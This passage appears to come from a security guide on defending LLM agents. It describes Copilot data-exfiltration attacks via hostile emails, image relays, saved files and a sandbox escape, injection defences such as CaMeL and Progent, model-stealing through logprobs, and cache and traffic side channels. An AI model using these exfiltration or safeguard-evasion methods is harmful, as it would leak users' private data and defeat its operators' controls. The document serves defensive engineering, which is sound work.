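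Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, because the attack required a click. Taler recommends cleaning a reply as the browser renders it and checking whether any permitted host will fetch a user-supplied address.

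### ReLeak and its three exits

The EchoLeak researchers returned to Copilot after Cato Networks bought their employer, Aim Security, in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks in *ReLeak*. AI agents helped the researchers find them by writing hostile emails, analysing Copilot's refusals and revising the next attempt, according to Antipov (2026) in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (roughly, "You don't even have to open the email").

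The source was again an email that Copilot retrieved during ordinary work, and the injection classifier again failed to stop it. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes Cato's finding that Copilot refused a direct instruction but complied when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. The attacks differed in how the data left:

| Exit | What contacted the attacker's server | Why existing controls failed | Patched in 2026 |
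|---|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's reply | Bing | The browser was allowed to contact Bing | 15 November |
| A file that Copilot created and saved | A background service that opened a link in the file | The request did not come from the browser | 11 November |
| Python code that Copilot ran | The code itself | The researchers got around the sandbox's network restrictions | 17 September |

Bing was already a known weakness. It was on the list of permitted destinations that Ravia published in 2025, and Taler had used it in SearchLeak. Cato reported its three attacks to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, after the SearchLeak fix, which had evidently left some routes through Bing open.

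A leak through a saved file is the hardest kind to detect from the chat window. The researchers reproduced the attack with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Antipov reports that Microsoft's servers sent the data one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Displaying the chat as plain text would not have stopped the leak.

The third exit was a code sandbox, an isolated environment in which Copilot runs programs. Microsoft states in its documentation that the sandbox allows no inbound or outbound traffic and that this prevents exfiltration, but the researchers sent data from it directly to an outside server. A customer who based a threat model on the documentation would have wrongly assumed that data could not leave through the sandbox.

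Both companies behind these disclosures sell security products and gain from publicity about serious flaws. Ravia's post, for example, ends by recommending Aim's own protection. Microsoft's patches are good evidence that the flaws existed, but Infosecurity Magazine found that only the sandbox flaw had a full public record when Cato published its report. The magazine also reports that Cato knew of no affected customers, though a customer might have had trouble noticing an attack in which Microsoft's own servers made the final request.

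### Allow-listed services as relays

In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack, the browser obeyed its content security policy and the data still reached the attacker. The policy controlled where the browser could send a request but had no control over what the receiving service did next. Let *A* be the hosts on the allow-list, and let *F*(*X*) be the hosts that those in *X* will contact when a request tells them to. Data can then reach

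*A* ∪ *F*(*A*) ∪ *F*(*F*(*A*)) ∪ …

If even one host in *A* will fetch any address, this set includes the attacker's server. Adding "only Microsoft services" to the threat model doesn't help, because Bing and Teams normally fetch outside addresses. Removing a relay from the list is better than trying to recognise stolen data in the requests it receives, since an attacker can encode the data in many ways.

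The file attack extends the problem beyond allow-lists. To find the exits, an engineer needs to list every component that displays, stores or reads the model's output, then check whether each one opens addresses, runs formulas or code, or passes the text to something else. The engineer adds anything that receives the text to the list and checks it too, until no new components appear.

This is different from blocking known leaks. Microsoft (2025) says that it deterministically blocks known exfiltration methods, and Cyber Security News lists HTML images and malicious links among them. Even when these blocks work as designed, they can't guarantee that they will stop a method missing from the list. A listed method can also get through if the check runs too late, as happened in 2026 when SearchLeak used an HTML image.

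### The assistant's staff web page

The retailer can avoid most of these problems because staff use its page only to read a draft, compare it with the order and decide whether to send it. The page can show the draft as plain text, escaping each piece as it arrives if staff want to watch the draft appear. It can also show the product photograph beside the draft, taking the image address from the retailer's catalogue rather than from the model's output.

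A link to the returns page is useful to customers, but the model doesn't need to write the web address. It can output a label such as "returns page", and the software can look up that label in a short list of the retailer's own pages. The schema for a reply would have two fields, the text and an optional label. The text field could still contain an address, so the software should run a pattern search for addresses and hold any draft that contains one. The search could miss an unusual address, so the plain-text display remains the main protection on the staff page.

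The content security policy should permit images only from the retailer's image server and scripts only from the application itself. Before adding the image server, the retailer should check whether it will resize a picture from any address it receives, which would make it a relay like Bing. If it will, the retailer should limit resizing to pictures already in the catalogue.

The page isn't the only place where a draft might go. Suppose the retailer also announces new drafts in a team chat, archives them and exports a weekly spreadsheet for managers. Its list of exits might look like this:

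| Component | What it might do with the draft | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Staff browser | Load an image or run code | Plain-text rendering, with a content security policy behind it |
| Team chat | Fetch an address to show a preview | Announce the order number and leave out the draft |
| Archive | Open links while indexing files | Store plain text and give the indexer no outside network access |
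| Spreadsheet | Treat a reply as a formula | Mark every cell as text |
| Customer's mail program | Load an image when the customer opens the reply | Send plain text only |

The last row shows a gap in the earlier rule that every reply must go to the address on the order record. Even when the right customer receives the email, an image in it may cause her mail program to send her details to a stranger. Replies therefore need both the address check and the plain-text format.

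Sending email as plain text reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Many mail programs turn anything that looks like a web address into a link, and some companies scan incoming email by opening the links. The retailer doesn't control this software and can't escape the text for every program its customers use. It therefore has more reason to keep customer data out of addresses before sending the email, by allowing only addresses that its own software inserted.

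### What human readers catch and miss

Cleaning the output protects the programs that process it, but a harmless-looking sentence can still mislead a person. Software can check a reply for unapproved links much more easily than it can recognise that the reply promises a free kettle the retailer never offered.

Microsoft recommends that users verify risky actions as the last line of defence. Having staff read a draft before it goes out can serve a similar purpose for text. A staff member who knows the returns policy would probably notice the free kettle, and would notice another customer's name if the page displayed the correct one next to the draft. The page should take these facts straight from the order database, because an attack that corrupted the draft could also corrupt a model-written summary of the order to match. The page should also label the checkout note as the customer's words.

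Staff also need to know what the model read. Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, but instructions in the EchoLeak email made it leave that email out. The retailer's software can avoid this problem by listing every passage it placed in the context, without asking the model. A staff member who saw an odd forum post in the list would have reason to check the reply more closely. A long list is less useful, because the software can record which passages were present but not which ones influenced the model.

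Users cannot prevent a leak by reading a response if the leak happens as soon as the response is displayed. Taler notes that a SearchLeak victim might see a strange response, but by then the data has already leaked. Users also cannot see hidden content, such as the real destination of a link that displays a familiar name. Displaying the response as plain text reveals the destination, but the text may still contain invisible characters, which the software should remove.

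Other errors are visible but still hard to catch. A draft may include a reasonably worded apology for a crack that never existed, and neither staff nor software can inspect the kettle. A draft might also give the wrong return deadline, and someone reading quickly might approve it because the rest is correct.

Successful attacks may be so rare that staff stop expecting them. If five of every 1,000 emails a day are hostile and each has a 0.5% chance of success, as in the earlier example, staff would see a bad draft about once every 40 days, after reading some 40,000 others. They would probably be reading less carefully by then. At two minutes each, reading every draft would also take about 33 hours a day, so several people would have to share the work, and each might see only one or two bad drafts a year.

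The retailer could ask staff to read fewer drafts more carefully. Software could release routine replies built from approved wording and send staff the rest, along with any draft that mentions an amount or order number missing from the customer's record. If that left 50 drafts a day, reading them would take less than two hours. The model should not choose which drafts staff read, because an attacker who influenced the reply could also influence that choice.

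## Securing tool calls

A staff member can correct a misleading draft before it goes out, but a refund takes effect as soon as the payment software runs. The retailer therefore has to check each tool call the model proposes before it runs.

### From proposal to action

When the model outputs a refund request, the retailer's software can handle it in four steps:

1. It parses the request and rejects anything that doesn't match the tool's schema, such as a refund with no amount.
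2. It adds facts from its own records, such as which customer's email the assistant is answering.
3. It applies the retailer's rules, which allow the call, refuse it or refer it to staff.
4. It carries out an allowed call and adds the result to the context. If it refused the call, it adds the refusal, so that the model can draft a suitable reply.

The deterministic check applies the rules to each tool call. Schema validation cannot replace it, because a request for a stranger's order has the same format as a request for the customer's own.

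Security engineers call software in this position a reference monitor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from a 1972 report by J. P. Anderson, who required a monitor to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. A second language model judging each call would be far too large to verify, and prompt injection might work on it too.

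### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two principles from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a paper about computers shared by many people, show what the retailer's rules should contain. The paper's opening section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, defines least privilege as giving every program and user "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It also defines complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

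To answer one customer's email, the assistant needs to see her orders, pay her a small refund and send her a reply. It can currently look up 20,000 orders, refund any of them and write to anybody. Under the principle of least privilege, the retailer should remove the permissions the assistant doesn't need for this task.

Complete mediation requires the check to be placed where every refund request must pass through it. If staff can also issue refunds through their web page, a check inside the assistant's code misses those requests, so the check belongs in the refund service, which handles both routes. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn against reusing the result of an earlier check. In an agent's loop, an order that qualifies for a refund on the second pass no longer qualifies on the third if the software has already paid the refund.

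A related principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse anything that no rule permits. Suppose a developer connects a tool for sending text messages and forgets to write a rule for it. If the software refuses every call, staff will soon notice that no messages are going out, but if it allows every call, they might not notice the missing rule until an attacker uses the tool.

### Limiting refunds

Because the refund software checks only the amount, the worst loss is still $50 on each of the 20,000 orders, or $1,000,000. To reduce this, the software can bind the conversation to the customer who wrote, before it calls the model. It then allows a refund for customer *c* only if

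*order* ∈ orders(*c*), 0 < *amount* ≤ $50, and *order* has had no earlier refund

With three orders, the customer can then get at most $150, however many emails she sends, because each order can be refunded only once. Without the one-refund limit, a model caught in a loop could refund the same kettle repeatedly.

The limit holds only if the software takes *c* from its own record of the conversation. If the refund tool had a field for the customer's name, the model could fill in somebody else's. The software must also make the check and record the refund in a single database operation. Otherwise, two requests for the same order might both pass the check before the software recorded either refund.

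Binding the conversation also requires knowing who wrote the email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a furniture retailer's chatbot with the same problem. It suggests asking for the customer's credentials when the chatbot tries an action such as starting a return, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session. The support assistant could reply to a refund request with a link to the retailer's login page. The refund tool should also have no field for a destination. If the software always refunds the card that paid for the order, someone who forges a customer's email address cannot collect the refund.

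### Limiting order lookup and outgoing email

The order lookup needs the same binding. The software should add the customer's number to the database query itself, so that a request for another customer's order finds nothing. It can also connect through a database account that can read orders but not change them, which limits the damage if the check has a bug.

For outgoing email, the software can fill in the recipient from the customer's record and leave the model to write only the text. The two limits protect against different attackers, and the retailer needs both:

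| | Model chooses the recipient | Software sends to the address on record |
|---|---|---|
| **Any order** | 20,000 customers' orders could go to a stranger | 20,000 customers' orders could go to whoever wrote |
| **The customer's own orders** | Three orders could go to a stranger | Three orders could go to their owner |

Adding a new tool can make any existing check inadequate. If the retailer later lets the assistant update customers' addresses, instructions in a forum post could cause it to change the address on record and then send the order details there. The software should therefore require a login before any change of address.

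Even harmless calls can be expensive in large numbers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list attacks that run up a company's bills, for example by trapping an agent in a loop. A limit of perhaps ten tool calls per email would stop a loop in the support assistant without affecting ordinary complaints.

### Dropping privileges to match the text

In his post for the NCSC, David C quotes a rule that leads to similar limits: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. In David C's example, a company would not give privileged tools to a random outsider, so it should not give them to a model reading that outsider's email.

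If a context holds text from several people, the natural extension is to keep only the privileges that all of them share:

privileges(context) = privileges(*w*₁) ∩ privileges(*w*₂) ∩ …, for every writer *w*ᵢ

The kettle customer may see her own three orders, so the assistant may look them up while it reads her email. A forum poster has no right to see them, so once his post enters the context, the assistant may no longer look them up. The retailer therefore can't have both the post and the order record in one context.

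Refunds are harder to fit under the rule, because customers have no right to issue refunds to themselves. One test is whether the retailer would put the same action on its website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' furniture chatbot can do only what customers could already do there, such as cancelling an order. The assistant can safely have a tool that refunds up to $50 if the retailer would offer customers a button that does the same, but should not have it otherwise.

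Narisetty and colleagues describe a much older version of the rule in Biba's 1977 integrity model. Under this model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level and can no longer write to anything above it. Their diagram of the model shows the program regaining its level only through a trusted channel, such as staff approval.

Under either version, the assistant can still use its full privileges before it reads the outside text. Several designs exploit this by having the assistant choose its actions before reading that text.

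### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build an agent that follows it, at least in part:

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Requests the developers did not foresee, and any reasoning about results |
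| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside data | The freedom to change course after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers | Tasks that do not divide into separate documents with simple answers |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | A planner that can respond to what the text says |
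| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the outside data | Cases that the program did not anticipate |
| Context-minimisation | Software deletes the user's request from the context once the model has used it to choose an action | Details that would have made the reply more helpful |

Most of these patterns protect the choice of action better than its content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. With plan-then-execute, the assistant decides before it opens the calendar that it will read the entries and send one email to the boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot add another email or change the recipient, but it can change the email's content.

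Plan-then-execute also does not protect the planner from attacks in the user's own request. That is acceptable for an assistant whose user is its owner, but the support assistant's user may be a fraudster. For the furniture chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore suggest the action-selector or context-minimisation pattern. With an action-selector, the retailer's model would match each email to an entry on a list such as "report damage", "track a parcel" and "ask a person", and software would carry out the matching action. A hostile email could make the model choose the wrong entry but could not add a new one.

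Context-minimisation would let the model write the reply too. The software would delete the customer's email after the model had chosen an action, then ask for a reply based only on the action and its result. Instructions in the email could no longer control the wording of the reply, but the reply could not mention the cracked lid. In a medical case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recover some of the lost detail by having the model fill in a form with no free-text fields. The retailer could use a similar form with fields for the product, the type of fault and the part affected.

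Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that most systems will need a combination of patterns. They also think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so they recommend building agents for particular applications.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines code-then-execute and the dual LLM pattern with labels on data. It works as follows:

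1. A planning model reads the trusted request and nothing else. It writes a complete program in a language similar to Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When a step requires somebody to read untrusted text, the interpreter calls a second, quarantined model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with the people who may read it.
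5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with the policy for that tool.

CaMeL normally trusts the user's request. The support assistant cannot do that, so the trusted request would have to come from the retailer, for example "handle this email under our refund policy". The planning model might then write this program, without having seen the email:

```
orders  = lookup_orders(customer)
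order   = quarantined("Which order is this about?", email, orders)
damaged = quarantined("Does it report damage? Yes or no", email)
if damaged == "yes":
    refund(order, min(order.price, 50))
reply   = quarantined("Draft a reply", email, order, policy)
send_email(customer.address, reply)
```

The email can influence the values of `order`, `damaged` and `reply`, but it cannot add a line to the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such designs, describes the split between the models as preventing an attacker from directing the program's control flow. The labels keep data from going where it should not.

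When the program combines two values, the result inherits restrictions from both:

origins(result) = origins(*a*) ∪ origins(*b*)

readers(result) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

Suppose anyone may read the forum, but only the customer and the staff may read her order record. Then only the customer and the staff may read a draft based on both sources. If a different program took the recipient's address from a forum post, the email tool's policy would block the message because the recipient would not be a permitted reader.

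The retailer would still have to write the policies. A strict policy might forbid payments that depend on any value from an outsider's email. In the program above, that would block every refund, since the email determines both `order` and `damaged`. The retailer would have to make an exception for refunds of up to $50 on the sender's own orders. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that information-flow systems often need such exceptions to stay usable, and that reviewers should scrutinise them most closely.

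Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, with OpenAI's o3 as the model, completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

CaMeL's threat model excludes some harms, such as an attacker's text making a summary misleading. Its designers also demonstrated two side channels, in which an observer learns private data from the program's behaviour rather than its output. If a program fetches a web page only when an order is over $100, whoever runs the page learns something about the order. Each leak may reveal only one yes-or-no answer, but 15 such answers are enough to identify one of the retailer's orders.

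### Costs in newer tests

The drop from 84% to 77% looks small partly because most AgentDojo tasks suit a fixed plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. For instance, an agent that has to pay the bill in a named file can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it opens the file.

Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that each require replanning and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request that the agent log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Agents using CaMeL or either of two other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Some filters blocked so many helpful instructions that the agent could do almost nothing. Li and colleagues judged none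 of the nine defences in their main comparison acceptable for real deployment.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model never sees the screen, so it has to write branches in advance for everything that might appear there. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

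Progent, another defence from 2025, is easier to add to an existing agent. As *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes it, a model reads the trusted request and writes a policy listing the tools the task needs and the limits on their use. Software then enforces the policy on every call. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's designers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

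Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test on part of AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but so did the share of tasks completed, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. They then tried an attack designed to persuade the model that writes Progent's policy, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They caution that this attack may have been weak, because disguising the request also made the agent less likely to act on it. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools of this kind, and the results have not been peer reviewed.

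These drawbacks matter less to the retailer than to the maker of a general assistant. *Evolution Under Fire* left CaMeL out of one set of tests because moving its interpreter and policies there would have meant replacing the core of the defence. But the retailer answers the same kinds of email every day, so its developers could write a program like the one above themselves, test it and use it for every complaint. They would not have to pay for a model to plan each reply, and staff could handle any emails the program did not fit.

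### Tools from other companies

Suppose the retailer adds a parcel-tracking tool that runs on a delivery company's server. Such servers often use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The server describes the tool to the assistant, the assistant sends the server a request, and the server returns a result.

The tool's description is a source that is easy to forget. It enters the context of every conversation where the tool is available, even if the model never calls the tool. A hostile description could contain instructions about when to pay refunds, which have nothing to do with parcels. The result is also a source, and the request is a sink because whatever the model puts in it leaves the company. If the delivery company counts as one more source and one more sink, the support assistant has sixteen paths instead of nine.

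The retailer can close most of the new paths by controlling the text itself. Its developers can write their own description of the tool instead of using the server's. If they do use the server's, they should review it, save a copy and have the software disable the tool whenever it changes, since the delivery company could change the description at any time. The request should contain only a tracking number, which the software copies from the order record. The software should accept only a fixed set of results, such as "in transit" or "delivered", along with a date.

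A tool that runs inside the retailer's application is more dangerous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a malicious calculator plugin that is triggered by a particular prompt and then acts with the agent's privileges. A check on tool calls would not stop it, because the plugin can act without a request from the model. The retailer should run third-party code as a separate program with no access to the credentials for refunds, orders or email.

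### Running code

Some agents have a tool that runs any program the model writes. A simple rule can check a refund against a $50 limit, but it can't determine everything an arbitrary program will do. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks that let attackers run their own code, often because the frameworks didn't adequately validate the inputs to their tools.

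The usual protection is a sandbox, which restricts what the program can reach instead of trying to predict what it will do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend allowing only the connections that the task needs. If the retailer wanted the assistant to calculate refunds on discounted orders, the sandbox could contain only the customer's three orders. It would have a limit on running time and no passwords or network connection, and the software would delete it after each conversation.

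Network access deserves the most attention, because it allows a program to send away anything it can read. Even a sandbox that can reach only one permitted server may leak data if that server forwards requests. The retailer should test the restriction by trying to connect from inside the sandbox to a server it controls. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's sandbox had no outside traffic, but the ReLeak researchers sent data out of it anyway.

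Even a sealed sandbox returns a result, which can carry private data back into the context. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this point about a database-analysis agent whose sandbox protects the server but not the data that appears in a chart. The retailer should apply the same output controls to a program's result as to any other text.

A narrower tool is often safer than a better sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise replacing the standard `find` command, which can run other programs on the files it finds, with a version that only searches. The retailer could likewise write a function that calculates discounted refunds, so the assistant would not need to run code.

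### Asking staff to approve actions

When no rule can settle a call, such as a refund of more than $50, the software can refer it to a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this effective in theory, but warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions and that people who find the prompts annoying may stop reading them. They cite studies of mental fatigue, privacy notices in apps and people's reliance on advice from algorithms. These studies give good reason to expect approval fatigue, but they do not measure how often people approve an agent's harmful actions.

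As with drafts, staff can check each tool call more carefully if they have fewer to check. If 1,000 emails a day led to 3,000 tool calls, reviewing each call for ten seconds would take more than eight hours. If the software referred only 20 large refunds to staff, they could spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours.

Staff also have to understand what they are approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that people who are not computer experts cannot judge most system commands, and that an attacker can choose commands that look innocent. A request to approve a refund can be much clearer, especially if it shows the customer's earlier refunds and, like the draft page, uses facts from the retailer's database. Once somebody approves the refund, the software should execute that exact call rather than ask the model to produce it again, because the second version might name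 a different order.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because no single mistake or deception can open it. The retailer could add this protection to its largest refunds by requiring two employees to approve any refund over $500, provided that each sees the request separately.

### Permitted actions that are still wrong

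Suppose the kettle arrived undamaged and the customer lies about the lid. She owns the order, the refund is under $50 and the order has had no earlier refund, so every check allows the payment. The CaMeL program would also issue the refund, because it depends on the quarantined model's answer about damage, which depends on her email.

Foerster and colleagues call a similar attack branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement on a web page imitated a cookie pop-up. The agent's plan included closing such pop-ups, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The attacker gave the agent false information about which branch to follow, but did not add any action to the plan.

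The same thing can happen without an attacker. A customer with three orders might write "the kettle I bought last month", and the model might refund the wrong order. Software could catch some of these mistakes by asking her to confirm the order number. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks in which untrusted text must drive an important action as the deepest open problem for these defences, and they know of no principled way to determine which of these tasks can be made secure.

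The retailer can still limit the total cost of such errors. The $150 limit applies to each customer, so a group of fraudsters with many accounts could collect it many times. A daily limit on automatic refunds, set a little above the normal total, would cap their combined gain. Once refunds reached that limit, the software should send further requests to staff instead of refusing them. Otherwise, fraudsters could use up the allowance every morning and leave honest customers without refunds for the rest of the day.

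## Interfaces the system diagram usually leaves out

The retailer can check every prompt, retrieved page, reply and tool call on its diagram and still leak information through the box labelled "model". That box is a commercial service that many companies share. It may return scores as well as words, it answers some requests faster than others, and outsiders can measure the size of its encrypted replies. The supplier decides which model answers each request and may let customers retrain the model.

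### Output scores

Some APIs return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. Some also let the caller add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's score before the softmax, for example to ban a word. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) combines these two options to copy part of a hosted model.

The attack depends on how a network produces its scores. The last step takes a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

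scores = *W* × hidden vector

In the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, 4,096 hidden numbers determine all 32,000 scores, so the scores cannot vary independently.

Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of "all", "the", "your" and "that", and a hidden vector of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its matrix turns these numbers into the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The score for "your" is always the sum of the scores for "all" and "the". Somebody who collected the lists of scores for many prompts could build every new list by combining two earlier ones. The number of lists needed to build all the others is the rank of the collection. Here the rank is at most two, the width of the hidden vector.

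The same happens in a real model, except that rounding errors blur the limit slightly. When Carlini and colleagues sent random prompts to Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the rank stopped rising after about 2,048 prompts.

Commercial APIs did not return complete lists of scores, so the researchers had to assemble them. An API that returned the five likeliest tokens would normally show the same few every time. By adding a large bias *B* to four other tokens, they could push those tokens into the top five beside the usual favourite, *R*. If *y* is a logprob that the API returns and *z* is an original score, then for each of the four tokens *i*

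*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

Repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary, four tokens at a time, gives every score relative to *R*. The costs for five OpenAI models were low:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
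| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The recovered matrix differs from the real one by an unknown transformation and is only one layer of the network. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the other layers and no immediate practical harm from someone copying this one.

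Google's PaLM-2 offered the same options. After the researchers reported the attack, both companies changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Removing logprobs alone would not have been enough, because an attacker who can still set a logit bias can find how large a bias each token needs before the model chooses it. The best version of that attack took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the API returned logprobs.

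The weights belong to the supplier, so the retailer loses little if somebody copies them. But it has a reason to keep the next-token probabilities private, because a customer might recover the system prompt if a chat page passed them to the browser. Zhou and colleagues cite research that reconstructed a model's prompt from these probabilities alone. The support assistant sends customers only text, so it doesn't expose the probabilities.

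### Response times and shared caches

As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. A supplier can store these values in a prompt cache and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. The model then processes only the rest of the request, so the first word of the reply usually arrives sooner. If several customers share the cache, one of them can send a guess, time the reply and learn whether someone else recently sent the same text.

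In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 suppliers for prompt caching (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times to the second account's prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

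The researchers detected caching at eight suppliers, and at seven of them unrelated customers shared a cache. OpenAI was one of the seven because one of its embedding models shared a cache this way. Its GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as OpenAI's documentation stated. At least five suppliers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI fixed the embedding model.

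Confirming a guessed prompt is much easier than recovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues tried to extend a partly known prompt one token at a time but could not reliably detect when one more token matched. A single wrong guess ruins every later step, because the match has to be exact from the beginning. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess in the cache. Gu and colleagues thought the attack might be easier against a standard form in which only a name or a number varies.

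Separating caches by customer protects a customer only if the supplier can tell customers apart. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its users' requests to many model suppliers. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept accounts separate when requests went to them directly. But OpenRouter normally sends everyone's requests under its own account, so the suppliers treated all its users as one customer, and text from one user produced cache hits for another at all three. The caches were separate again when users supplied their own account keys.

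At Groq, timing did not reveal cache sharing clearly enough to pass Fahey's statistical test, but a response field that reported how many tokens came from the cache showed a hit every time. The same field revealed sharing in 4.8% of requests at OpenAI. A supplier that delayed fast answers to hide cache hits would therefore also have to remove this field. Fahey warns that attackers could reconstruct other users' prompts, but the experiment only detected text that Fahey had chosen in advance.

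The retailer is in a similar position to OpenRouter, because it sends every customer's email to the supplier under one account. Even if the supplier isolates accounts perfectly, one customer's email may speed up the answer to another's. Customers have no useful way to measure this difference through the support assistant, since replies go by email and often wait for staff. A live chat would make the difference easier to measure, and the retailer's software would add the correct system prompt in front of each guess. The software could prevent matches between customers by starting each context with a random string different for every customer. The retailer would then pay full price to process the system prompt again for each new customer.

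### The size and timing of encrypted messages

A company that runs part of the network between the retailer and its supplier cannot read their encrypted messages, but it can see when each one passes and how long it is. The usual encryption adds a nearly constant amount to the length of the text:

size of encrypted message = size of text + constant

Many services stream a reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so the size of each message reveals the length of its token. Weiss and colleagues describe an attack that used these lengths to reconstruct 29% of the responses from commercial assistants and to infer the topic of 55%.

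In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. They asked 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. A score of 100% would mean that a classifier found every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models, but between 71% and 84% for Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models.

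McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The data cannot support that claim. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.026% at the 95% confidence level. That is 2.6 false alarms in 10,000 conversations, or about 13 for every target conversation found. They also advise reading the projection cautiously.

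Suppliers can hide token lengths with padding. According to Paganini's *AI chat privacy at risk*, OpenAI and later Microsoft added a field of random text to each piece of a streamed reply, and Mistral did something similar. xAI also fixed the problem, but other suppliers declined to act or did not respond. All the scores above predate these fixes, which arrived between August and October 2025.

In tests on GPT-4o mini, none of the measures removed the signal:

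| Measure | Classifier's score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models tested. Fake messages don't slow the reply, but they double or triple the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or, who work for Microsoft, judged that Microsoft's padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques.

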